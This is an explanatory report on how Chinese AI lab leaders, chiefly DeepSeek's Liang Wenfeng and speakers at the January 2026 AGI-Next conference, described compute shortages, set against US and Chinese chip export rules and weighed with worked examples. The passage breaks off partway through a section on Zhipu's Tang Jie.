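# Chinese AI lab leaders on compute as their main limit: what they said from 2024 to 2026 and how far to believe it

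## Which chips could Chinese labs buy, and what does it mean to be short of compute?

Compute is the processing capacity used to make and run AI models, supplied mostly by specialised chips running for a given time. Since 2024 the leaders of several Chinese AI companies have said that they have too little of it, and that the shortage holds them back more than any lack of money or talent. Their remarks bear on a policy dispute, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If the shortage is real and those export controls cause it, the controls are slowing Chinese AI, but the remarks alone don't establish either condition.

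The speakers come from five companies. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and is its chief executive. He also co-founded its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022. Only four other Chinese companies held that many at the time, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The other four speakers appeared at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Lin Junyang then led technical work on the Qwen models at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group. Yang Zhilin is founder and chief executive of Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi chatbot. Tang Jie is a founder and the chief scientist of Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, is chief AI scientist at Tencent,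 the owner of WeChat.

### The US rules and the chips made to fit them

Nvidia, a US company, designs the chips these labs most want. The A100 was its best AI chip when the first controls took effect, and the H100 was about to replace it. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The A800, H800 and H20 are weaker versions of these chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with the US rules. Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative.

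| Date | US side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls, covering the A100 and H100; the chip rules take effect on 21 October | |
| 17 October 2023 | Tighter thresholds, covering the A800 and H800; effective date 16 November | |
| 9 April 2025 | H20 now needs a licence; on 14 April Washington makes this indefinite | |
| August 2025 | First H20 licences | |
| 15 September 2025 | | Preliminary antitrust finding against Nvidia |
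| 8 December 2025 | President Trump says the US will allow H200 sales | |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 licences, from 15 January | Reports that Beijing will allow purchases only in special circumstances |
| May 2026 | Clearance for about ten Chinese buyers of the H200 | Ban on the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming chip made for China |
| August 2026 | | First small H200 batches enter the mainland |
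| November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China | Beijing still withholds approval for large imports |

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the first rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules restricted a chip only if it exceeded both a threshold for processing power and one for interconnect speed, the rate at which chips pass data to each other. Nvidia therefore kept the processing power and lowered the interconnect speed. It made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s, industry sources told CSIS, while the H800 took some minor redesign.

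For about a year, until the US tightened its rules in October 2023, Chinese labs could lawfully buy chips close to the best in the world. Nvidia's sales to China in those twelve months passed $9 billion, although that figure includes some chips with little use in AI. US officials had expected a special chip for China to take years, and had assumed that Chinese customers would meanwhile use the V100, a product from 2017. According to former officials, they knew by December 2022 that this was wrong, but took another ten months to change the rules.

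The second round, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), dropped interconnect speed as a test and added "performance density", processing power relative to the chip's area. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a data-centre chip needs a full licence if its total processing performance, an index of operations per second, reaches 4,800, or if it reaches 1,600 and the chip's performance density is 5.92 or more. A senior US official said the new rules would halt sales of the A800 and H800, according to the South China Morning Post's *US further restricts China from AI chips to hinder military development*.

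The 2023 rule also applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which now needed licences to buy the same chips. But it did not stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through foreign cloud providers, including American ones, as CSET pointed out. A count of the chips inside China can therefore understate the compute that Chinese labs use.

Nvidia next tried the H20, which gave up much of the processing power but kept fast memory, so it is better suited to answering users' requests than to training. By February 2025 Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were raising their H20 orders because of demand for DeepSeek's low-priced models, as Nellis reported for Reuters. The April restriction cut off these sales. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report published by Fidelity, takes both April dates from Nvidia's own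 disclosure. The restriction was eased that summer. Fortune (2025) dates the first licences to July, but Nvidia has told investors August. The licences added little to supply, since Nvidia earned only about $60 million under them.

Washington allowed a far stronger chip, the H200. President Trump announced the decision on 8 December 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule itself, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the "presumption of denial", under which the bureau rejected applications by default, with case-by-case review for chips whose processing performance is below 21,000. That limit is more than four times the level at which the 2023 rule requires a licence.

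Exports still carry heavy conditions. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must certify that no US customer will wait longer as a result, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment. Applications to supply Chinese companies' data centres in third countries still face the presumption of denial.

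### Beijing's own restrictions

China's steps are harder to date because several reached companies as instructions rather than published rules. One exception is the antitrust finding of September 2025, in which China's regulator objected that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling degraded chips, as US rules required. That finding put pressure on the seller, while other measures targeted the buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips* describes an order to technology companies to buy Chinese chips and instructions to customs officers to stop H200s at the border.

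Within days of the American H200 rule, Beijing signalled that it would allow purchases only in "special circumstances", according to the market-news site investingLive (*US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions*, 2026). In May, China again restricted purchases as the United States allowed them. The newsletter chinaaidispatch, in *Conceded*, cites a Reuters report of 14 May that the United States had cleared about ten buyers, and dates China's ban on the RTX 5090D V2 to 15 May. Tom's Hardware confirms the ban but gives no date, so the date relies on the newsletter.

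By August Beijing was issuing its own import licences case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, while Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland, to protect demand for domestic chips, and told them they could ship it to Hong Kong. These details come from Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story that relays a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources.

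Hong Kong is a convenient place to store the chips under both sets of rules. It lies outside the mainland's customs border, and a US licence for China covers it because US export law treats it as part of China, whereas a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for example, would fall under the stricter policy. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

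The firmest confirmation that Beijing also limits the supply comes from Nvidia, which is accountable under US securities law for what it tells investors. In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia said that the Chinese government had restricted the licensed H200 sales. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping the chips to China but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which cites Reuters.

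### Training, experiments and inference

A lab spends compute in three ways, and a leader who complains of a shortage may have any of them in mind.

Training compute goes into producing a model. DeepSeek published an unusually clear figure for V3, its model of December 2024: 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800s, which at $2 an hour comes to about $5.6 million. Imagine a lab with 20,000 such chips. Running day and night, they supply 480,000 chip-hours a day, so a run of that size would take up the whole stock for just under six days. (In practice a lab would use fewer chips for longer.)

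For the rest of the year, labs use their chips mostly for the other two purposes. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas before a full training run, and many of those ideas fail. CSIS quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who calls the final run "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost". A cheap final run therefore doesn't prove that a lab has chips to spare.

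Inference compute is the computing power used to answer users' requests with a finished model. The amount needed grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each request. When inference and research need the same chips, labs tend to delay research, because experiments can wait but customers who wait too long for an answer go to a competitor.

Suppose the lab with 20,000 chips uses 8,000 to serve its users and the other 12,000 for training and experiments. If usage doubles and each request takes as much compute as before, serving needs 16,000 chips and leaves 4,000 for research, a cut of two thirds. A successful product can therefore make a lab's shortage worse, at least until the lab uses the revenue to get more chips.

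A lab can ease a compute shortage in two ways. The first is to make its models more efficient. If it halves the compute per request, it can serve twice the users on the same chips. Such savings seldom leave chips idle, though. Dario Amodei, the head of the US lab Anthropic, has argued that companies put efficiency gains into training smarter models, a point that CSIS uses to explain why US labs keep building bigger data centres. The second is to serve users on chips that are poor at training. If the lab obtains 8,000 H20s and moves its users onto them, it frees 8,000 H800s for research, so a ban on an "inference chip" can hurt training too.

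### When compute is the binding constraint

Every AI lab would like more chips, so a lab leader who says this tells outsiders very little. The stronger claim is that compute is the binding constraint, meaning that more compute would currently raise the lab's output most, while more of the other inputs would add little. A lab with fewer chips than an American rival can still be held back mainly by weak data or a lack of good researchers.

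Whether more money would help depends on what money can buy. Take the same lab, with 20,000 chips and 10 billion yuan to spend, and suppose that a chip normally costs 250,000 yuan once installed. (The prices here are invented for the example.)

| | Price per chip | Chips that 10 billion yuan buys | Total chips | Chips from a further 5 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at market price | 250,000 yuan | 40,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
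| Chips at a premium | 750,000 yuan | about 13,300 | about 33,300 | about 6,700 |
| No chips for sale | none | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |

When the lab can buy at market price, it triples its stock of chips. If an investor then adds 5 billion yuan, it buys another 20,000. Its leader may well complain of too few chips, but the lab lacks money.

When no one will sell the lab chips, its 10 billion yuan stays in the bank, and another 5 billion would too. The lab could spend the money on hiring, but doubling its staff from 200 researchers to 400 would cut each one's share of the 20,000 chips from 100 to 50. The new researchers would still bring ideas, including ways to save compute, so the money has some use. But it can't get the lab more chips, so a leader who says "our problem is chips, not money" is right in this case.

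In the middle row, chips are available through resellers, smugglers or a supplier with a long queue, but at three times the normal price, so each yuan buys a third as many. One leader could fairly call this market a chip shortage, and another could fairly call it a funding problem. In practice, premiums also tend to rise as a buyer asks for more, so a rich company may be able to afford a few thousand chips but not a hundred thousand.

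There is some sign of a premium in China. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a mainland quote for a server with eight H200s in late October 2026 was roughly triple its level a year earlier, though no sale was confirmed. The 25 per cent US tariff on these chips probably didn't cause the rise, since Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. Memory is a more likely cause, because servers need a lot of it and chinaaidispatch reports that memory contract prices nearly doubled in a single quarter of 2026. One quote is not enough to show how much of the rise comes from a shortage of chips.

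## What has Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said about chips?

Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks in public. Most of what outsiders know about his views on chips comes from two interviews with Waves (暗涌), an outlet of the Chinese business-news company 36Kr, and from a closed meeting with investors in May 2026, whose transcript leaked two months later.

### The interviews with Waves

Yu (2023) interviewed Liang for *The Madness of High-Flyer* in May 2023, just after High-Flyer had named its new model-building company DeepSeek. Liang described chips as something the hedge fund already owned. It had started with one "card" (the usual Chinese unit for counting AI chips), and had 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and later 10,000. Yao (2026) quotes this passage in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*. Liang said that many people would suspect a hidden business logic behind the purchases, but that the main motive was curiosity. At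 the time of the interview, the US chip controls were seven months old, but Chinese companies could still legally buy the A800 and H800.

Liang made his best-known remark on chips in the second interview, in July 2024, which ChinaTalk published in English translation as *Deepseek*. The interviewer asked whether DeepSeek had a financing plan, and Liang replied that it had no plans to raise money in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, and added that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

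Liang made the remark in answer to a question about fundraising, speaking for one company with a rich hedge fund behind it. He compared chips with money and did not mention talent. When the interviewer asked more broadly how Chinese companies could afford to innovate, Liang said they lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. He also said that the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, and that the top 50 experts in the field might not be in China. The 2024 interview is therefore not proof that he ranked chips above talent.

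In the same interview, Liang estimated that Chinese labs might need four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He thought the best Chinese work might trail by a factor of two in model structure and training dynamics (how well a training run turns computation into learning), and by another factor of two in how efficiently it used data. ChinaTalk's English translation has "four times more", which could be read as five times as much, but the two factors multiply to four.

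This estimate measures a shortage of know-how, and it would hold even if Chinese labs could buy every chip they wanted. A Chinese lab would need four million chip-hours to match what a foreign lab does with one million. If it also had only a quarter of the chips, it would do a sixteenth as much useful training in the same time. Liang said that DeepSeek was trying to close the efficiency gap and was studying new model structures to build stronger models with limited resources.

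DeepSeek's researchers have also complained about compute under their own names. In their technical report on V3.2, a model from December 2025, they concede that it has less world knowledge than the leading closed models, attribute this to less total training compute, and say they plan to use more in future. This covers only one weakness of one model, but it is firmer evidence than anything in the leaked transcript because DeepSeek published it.

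### Where the transcript comes from

By 22 July 2026 a 42-page PDF was spreading on Chinese social media. Its title describes it as the transcript of an investor meeting with Liang, and it dates the recording to 20 May and the text to 16 July. According to a note in the file, reproduced by Yao, speech-recognition software transcribed about 3 hours 44 minutes of audio, and an AI tool then tidied the text without telling the speakers apart. Some names and numbers may be wrong, according to the note, which refers readers to the original recording.

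Yao looked for that recording inside and outside China and found neither the audio nor any confirmation from Liang or DeepSeek. The main support for the document comes from the newspaper National Business Daily. Li and Wen (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek said the meeting took place in May and the content was authentic. DeepSeek had not answered the newspaper's questions by publication. Three days later it had still not officially confirmed the document, according to Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*.

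The investor is unnamed in the article. The account is reliable for the gist but not for each figure, because few people could remember two months later whether they had heard "ten" or "several tens".

There are other signs that the document is real. Bloomberg Law reported on 22 May, from unnamed sources, that Liang had restated his commitment to open source and to artificial general intelligence (AGI) at one or more investor meetings. The document also matches the 52 remarks in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet elsewhere. The outlet had gathered them from several sources over the previous month, though it warned that its wording might differ slightly from the original. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recounts that Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which he would hardly have done over a forgery.

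It is therefore probably a fair record of the meeting, though any single word or number may be wrong. Someone further edited a full Chinese copy, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, by adding speaker labels and masking the name of a competitor, which National Business Daily gives as Zhipu.

### Is compute the whole gap?

Liang was speaking to prospective investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, according to the bilingual text from Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China.

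In the transcript, Liang said that only resources separated DeepSeek from the United States: "we don't have that many cards". He added that all the visible differences, in talent, model capability and applications, "can be regarded as" differences in compute. The business outlet Yicai saw minutes of the meeting, and Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes him from them as saying that the biggest gap "lies in resources".

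Liang also attributed the apparent talent gap to a shortage of chips. He estimated that slightly less than half of the smartest Chinese researchers stay in China, and said that who leaves is fairly random, so those who stay are about as able as those who go. But researchers in China have fewer chips, so they run fewer experiments and learn less. This explanation is plausible, though Liang gave no evidence of how large the effect is.

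Some of Liang's other remarks at the meeting don't fit the claim well. He said that data made up almost half of a model, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were busy labelling it, which means preparing and marking the examples a model learns from. He said that American labs had started earlier, that China would need about a year to catch up, and that neither money nor chips determined how fast it could do so, although a little earlier he had complained that labelling was too expensive. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) has both remarks in English. He also described continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning as an employee does, as the next big problem, and said that early research on it needed ideas and very few chips.

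Earlier still, he had told the investors that DeepSeek was "certainly not short of resources". He was then discussing whether DeepSeek would reach AGI at all, so this does not necessarily contradict his later remarks. He said that only the break-up of his team could prevent that, while anything else would delay it by a year or so. Together, the remarks suggest that he thinks compute determines when DeepSeek will reach AGI but has little bearing on whether it will.

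### Twenty thousand chips and one twentieth of the compute

According to the transcript, DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalents" in May 2026. The H presumably refers to Nvidia's H series, most likely the H100 or H800. Most of the chips had arrived in the previous month or two. More were on the way, nearly all from Nvidia, and Liang said he would buy as many as he could get at a reasonable price.

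That figure is surprisingly low, since ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview cites a guess by the analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek already had more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. Patel may have guessed too high, or he may have counted weaker H20s and chips that belonged to High-Flyer. Liang evidently didn't mean the figure he gave to be public, because the host asked the investors not to pass on sensitive figures and named the card count as an example.

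Liang gave several estimates of China's lag in quick succession. He put it at 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and then said that "simply put" China was two years behind. In the next sentence he said one to two years. Two news reports give ranges that exclude the two-year figure. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports 6 to 18 months, and Phoenix Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) reports 12 to 18.

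In the same passage, Liang said that China was one to two years behind but did the job with a twentieth of the American compute. He called this a "narrative" (叙事) and said he wanted to rewrite it, so that China would use more than a twentieth as much compute as the US and trail by only three or six months. He did not say what the fraction compared. If he was comparing DeepSeek's 20,000 chips with an American stock, that stock would be 400,000 chips, which could describe a single company but not the whole country. The fraction could equally refer to the compute used for one model. It is best read as a slogan that gives the rough size of the compute gap.

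It is also consistent with Liang's 2024 estimate that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute for the same result. A lab that arrives a year or two late can use methods that others have worked out in the meantime. Liang made a similar point when he said that being behind gives DeepSeek more time to find clever ways of doing the work.

### How compute sets the size of DeepSeek's models

Liang said that DeepSeek works out how large a model its resources allow and trains one of that size, but he did not think that size was sufficient. He argued that when people in Silicon Valley say larger models have stopped bringing gains, they are describing Silicon Valley, and that Chinese labs are still far from that point.

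Liang measured model size in active parameters, the numerical weights a model uses to process each word fragment. Their number largely determines how much computation the model needs. He said the largest American models have about 800 billion and the largest Chinese ones have tens of billions. The American figure can only be an estimate, because the leading US labs don't publish it.

Liang said DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to train a model with 800 billion active parameters. The research group Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend 950 has roughly half the performance of an H100, so the job would take the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, or five times DeepSeek's whole stock in May. Liang added that even the money from the funding round would not cover it.

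The 200,000 chips cover only the training run. Liang conceded that DeepSeek could force such a run through, but said it could not do enough research beforehand. Labs test ideas on small models first because a mistake in a very large run can waste months of work on all their chips. He is therefore complaining as much about a lack of compute for experiments as for training. For the time being, DeepSeek would keep experimenting on models with tens of billions of active parameters, where it still had much to learn. He hoped to start training a model with about 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026, or failing that in 2027.

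One of these figures is probably a transcription error. According to one sentence of the transcript, DeepSeek has only enough resources for experiments at the scale of "ten B", or 10 billion active parameters. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) therefore reports that the company can support only models of around 10 billion parameters. But the surrounding sentences have "several tens of B" (几十B), and V3 already had 37 billion active parameters in 2024. The transcription software most likely dropped the syllable for "several".

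By Liang's account, the shortage of compute hurts research and training most, and he complained much less about inference. He said that revenue from business customers would ultimately depend on demand, not compute, at least with current technology. Yet he also told the investors that sales could reach several hundred million dollars a year if demand kept growing and DeepSeek could buy more chips. Capacity to serve users has also been tight at times. He recalled that DeepSeek first set a high price for one of its models because it feared too much demand, then cut the price to a quarter of that level.

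### The Huawei chips

Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950s, while the big internet companies were getting perhaps more than 100,000. Liang equated four of these chips with one of Nvidia's latest, so DeepSeek's allotment was equivalent to only 4,000 of Nvidia's B series, the generation after the H series. He said the chips could train a model of the current generation but not the next, and that they didn't mean very much. By Epoch AI's ratio, they match about 8,000 H100s, which is two fifths of what DeepSeek had in May. That would be a large addition, and is small only compared with what Liang would need to train the next model.

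He gave a different reason for buying them, which was to help Huawei develop its software. Chinese chips have long had a reputation for being hard to use, because most AI code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. DeepSeek was working on tools for TileLang, a programming language that makes it easier to write the same code for other chips. Liang expected everyone to see within a year that the software problem was solved.

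TechNews turned this into a headline that Huawei could shake off Nvidia within a year. In the transcript, the one-year timeline applies only to the software. Liang said the one remaining problem was how many chips Huawei could make. He expected it to persist from 2026 through 2028, though probably not for five years. Liang has also told investors he expects Huawei to start delivering training chips to DeepSeek as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

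He also said that Chinese chips would have a hard time replacing Nvidia's if he could buy Nvidia's in a normal market. Because he couldn't, he said, everyone was being forced to make the Chinese chips work.

### The "noncompliant" cards

Liang said "we can buy some noncompliant cards" while explaining why the internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did. The Chinese term, 不合规, means not conforming to the rules. Liang didn't say whose rules he meant, either there or in the surrounding sentences.

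American rules are the obvious candidate, because DeepSeek was expecting large deliveries of Nvidia machines and Liang told the investors that B200s, which US rules kept from Chinese buyers, would be worth having in any number. Chinese rules also fit. Beijing had been pressing companies to buy domestic chips, and Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 just days before the meeting. A company could therefore hold a chip that US rules allowed but its own government disapproved of.

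The comparison with the internet companies is inconclusive. Groups such as Alibaba and Tencent have reason to fear US penalties because they have foreign investors and business abroad, and they also depend on the goodwill of Chinese regulators. A smaller private company might feel less constrained by either.

The remark has other weaknesses as evidence. Liang said that DeepSeek *can* buy such cards, not that it had bought any. Software transcribed the remark from an unpublished recording, and it could have confused the Chinese words for "compliant" and "noncompliant", which differ by one syllable. ChinaTalk's translation, "acquire some noncompliant chips", rightly keeps the ambiguity. The remark suggests that DeepSeek had a source of chips that larger companies avoided, but it isn't an admission that the company broke US export rules.

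## What have researchers at Qwen, Zhipu, Moonshot and Tencent said?

Unlike Liang, the other four speakers made most of their known remarks publicly on one day, at the AGI-Next conference, which Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in January 2026. Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong that week. There are two English translations. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* covers the talks and the panel, but cuts a 40-page Chinese transcript by half. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* covers only the panel and translates it more loosely, but includes some exchanges ChinaTalk left out.

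Lin, Tang and Yao sat on the panel with Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot gave a talk but was not on the panel. Most of the remarks about chips came in reply to the last question from the moderator, Li Guangmi. He asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what that would take. He did not ask whether chips held back the speakers' own labs more than money or talent did, so their answers are only indirect evidence on that question.

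The table sorts these statements, together with one that Moonshot's president made at the World Economic Forum in Davos the same month.

| Speaker | Kind of statement | What the speaker stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Lin Junyang, Qwen | Compute is the main limit (by implication) | Deliveries to customers leave little compute for research |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | Compute is one limit among several | Too few people take research risks |
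| Zhang Yutong, Moonshot | Compute is a limit, with no ranking against others | Scarcity made the company efficient |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Did not say so | Getting more intelligence from each unit of investment |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | Did not say so | Getting more from each unit of training data |

### Lin Junyang and the cost of deliveries

Lin, whom English-language reports often call Justin Lin, first said that the question was dangerous, because a speaker at such an event isn't supposed to pour cold water on everything. He then said that US compute might exceed "ours" by one to two orders of magnitude (10 to 100 times). It isn't clear whether "ours" meant China's compute or Alibaba's, and such a wide range is only a rough impression.

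Lin also said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, whereas at Qwen "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". Deliveries are the work Qwen owes to customers, many of whom come through Alibaba Cloud. Lin was therefore describing a shortage of compute for experiments, because customer work comes first.

The two gaps multiply. Suppose an American lab has ten times Qwen's compute and spends half of it on research, while Qwen spends 90 per cent on deliveries. For every 100 units of compute at Qwen, 10 go to research. The American lab has 1,000 units and puts 500 into research, so a tenfold gap in chips becomes a fiftyfold gap in research. (Lin gave no such percentages.)

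Lin came closer than any other speaker at AGI-Next to calling compute the main limit. But he did not compare it with money or talent, and he also blamed the caution of wealthy Chinese investors. In Geopolitechs' version, he had described the infrastructure bottleneck as global earlier in the panel.

When Li pressed him for a number, Lin said "I think it's 20%" and added that this was already very optimistic. Both translations give 20 per cent, but the press mostly reported "less than 20%", including Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg, and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Reporters probably took "very optimistic" to mean that 20 per cent was an upper limit, which goes slightly beyond what he said.

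Other reports changed Lin's statement more. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributes the estimate to researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups, although Yao of Tencent had called the probability "quite high". Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) also credits it to several people and applies it to China's chance of leading the next research paradigm, whereas Lin was asked about the leading company.

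According to Business Today's headline, Lin explained "why US export controls give America edge". The Decoder and Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) also report that the speakers cited the controls. No one on the panel mentions them in either translation. Everyone in the room knew about the controls, and the speakers may have avoided the subject out of tact. But Lin said research lacked compute because customers used it up.

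### Do rich or poor labs innovate more?

Lin then raised what he called a long-standing question, whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor, and made a case for the poor. Business Today quoted the question without his answer, which makes it sound like a lament.

He said rich labs sometimes waste chips by training many things that turn out to be useless. Poor labs can't afford to, so they have to design their algorithms together with the computing systems that run them to get more work out of each chip. Rich labs have little incentive to do this.

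Lin's talk earlier in the day contained a good example, though he didn't present it as one. Qwen's small models began with a 1.8-billion-parameter model that the team used for in-house tests because it lacked the computing power to run every experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model. With the same training data, a test on the smaller model needs roughly a quarter of the computation. A junior colleague persuaded Lin to release the small model, since many students couldn't run experiments on the larger one either and needed something to graduate with. Phone makers then asked for a size in between, and what had begun as a way to save computation grew into a range of products.

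Lin hoped that scarcity might also lead Chinese companies to design models and chips together. Alibaba had missed one chance to do so. A new chip took three years to produce, so in 2021 its chip team asked him whether models would still use the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, by then. He said he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The Transformer was still standard three years later, and he told the audience he regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

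The argument's weak point is the word "waste", because a lab can't know beforehand which experiments will prove useless. If it runs fewer experiments, it also makes fewer discoveries. Scarcity encourages labs to make existing methods more efficient, but it is much less clear that it helps them find new ones. Lin seems to have accepted this. He said the chance of such innovation was real but not very large, and he gave his 20 per cent estimate after making the case for the poor. Li asked whether the widening compute gap frightened him. In Geopolitechs' version, Lin replied that people in the field can't let themselves be afraid, and that he could accept not being the best in the world if Qwen's models solved real problems.

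### The chips inside Alibaba

Lin no longer leads Qwen. He submitted his resignation on 3 March 2026, less than two months after the conference, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, approved it on 5 March, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). In August Lin launched his own company, Pragmatik Labs, with money from investors including Tencent and a state fund, according to Dina's *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (2026).

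Within hours of his announcement, employees at an emergency staff meeting on 4 March asked why outside customers could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Alibaba's own model teams were short of it. Cheng reports this in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, citing 36Kr. Zhou Jingren, the cloud unit's chief technology officer, answered that the team had long worked with limited resources and attributed the difference to "several historical factors". Qwen insiders had also told 36Kr that limited computing capacity and infrastructure support were slowing work on new models.

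None of these reports gives the shortage as Lin's reason for leaving. A report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, translated in Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*, points to a reorganisation. Alibaba planned to split the Qwen team by function, which reduced Lin's responsibilities and went against his view that the people who train models should work closely with those who build the infrastructure. Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, cites a source who blamed Alibaba's practice of having teams compete on the same project. Compute may have added to the ill feeling, but the reported evidence for that is about the staff, not Lin himself.

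The staff's question still affects how to read Lin's January remark. Alibaba had chips and was renting them to outsiders, including start-ups building their own large models. US rules can reduce Alibaba's total stock of chips, but Alibaba decides how many Qwen gets. Part of Qwen's shortage therefore came from a business decision, possibly a sensible one, since cloud customers bring in revenue and experiments mostly don't.

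Qwen was short of staff as well as compute. The employees complained about hiring limits at the same meeting. Cheng put Qwen's core team at slightly more than 100 people, while the ByteDance team that trains its main models reportedly had close to 2,000.

### Yao Shunyu on people who take risks

Yao was the optimist on the panel. He argued that once someone has shown that something is possible, Chinese teams copy it quickly and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. Tencent had named him chief AI scientist only the month before, so he was probably drawing more on what he had seen at OpenAI and in the wider industry than on Tencent's chip supply.

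He treated compute as a possible bottleneck, asking, "If compute ultimately becomes the bottleneck, can we solve the compute problem?" He said China had plenty of electricity and good infrastructure, and that the main bottlenecks were production capacity, especially lithography, and the software ecosystem. Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, and China cannot yet make the most advanced kind. His point about software presumably referred to the lack of mature tools for Chinese chips, which Liang also complained about.

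That wording is ChinaTalk's. Geopolitechs' translation omits the condition and has Yao saying that China must overcome hardware bottlenecks "like lithography and compute". A reader who saw only that version would think he was describing a present shortage. In both versions, Yao then names a weak domestic market for business software as another obstacle, before turning to people and culture, which he calls more important than either obstacle.

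He said China has many talented researchers but perhaps too few who will risk their time on a new paradigm. Researchers there will take on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, because it is proven to work, even though it is hard. They hold back from long-term memory or continual learning because no one knows whether the work will succeed. He attributed this partly to time, since OpenAI started in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023, and partly to a fondness for leaderboards, which he said DeepSeek did not share.

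Scarcity may explain some of this caution. A lab with few spare chips has good reason to avoid experiments that may fail, and Lin's account of Qwen fits that explanation. But Liang told his investors that early research on continual learning needed very few chips, and Yao said Chinese researchers were avoiding that problem too. More chips would probably not have made much difference there.

The Decoder and TechCentral both reported that Yao saw the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical hurdle. This is a fair summary of his view of the technical hurdles, but neither article mentions that he ranked culture above them. eWeek did quote him on the missing "risk-taking spirit".

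### Tang Jie on closed models and poor returns

Tang made his best-known remark in his talk, not on the panel. Zhipu had just released more of its work openly, and he warned the audience not to conclude from such releases that China had overtaken the United States. He said the real answer was probably that "our gap might still be widening", because American models are mostly closed. Chinese labs, he said, were competing in open source and making themselves feel good.

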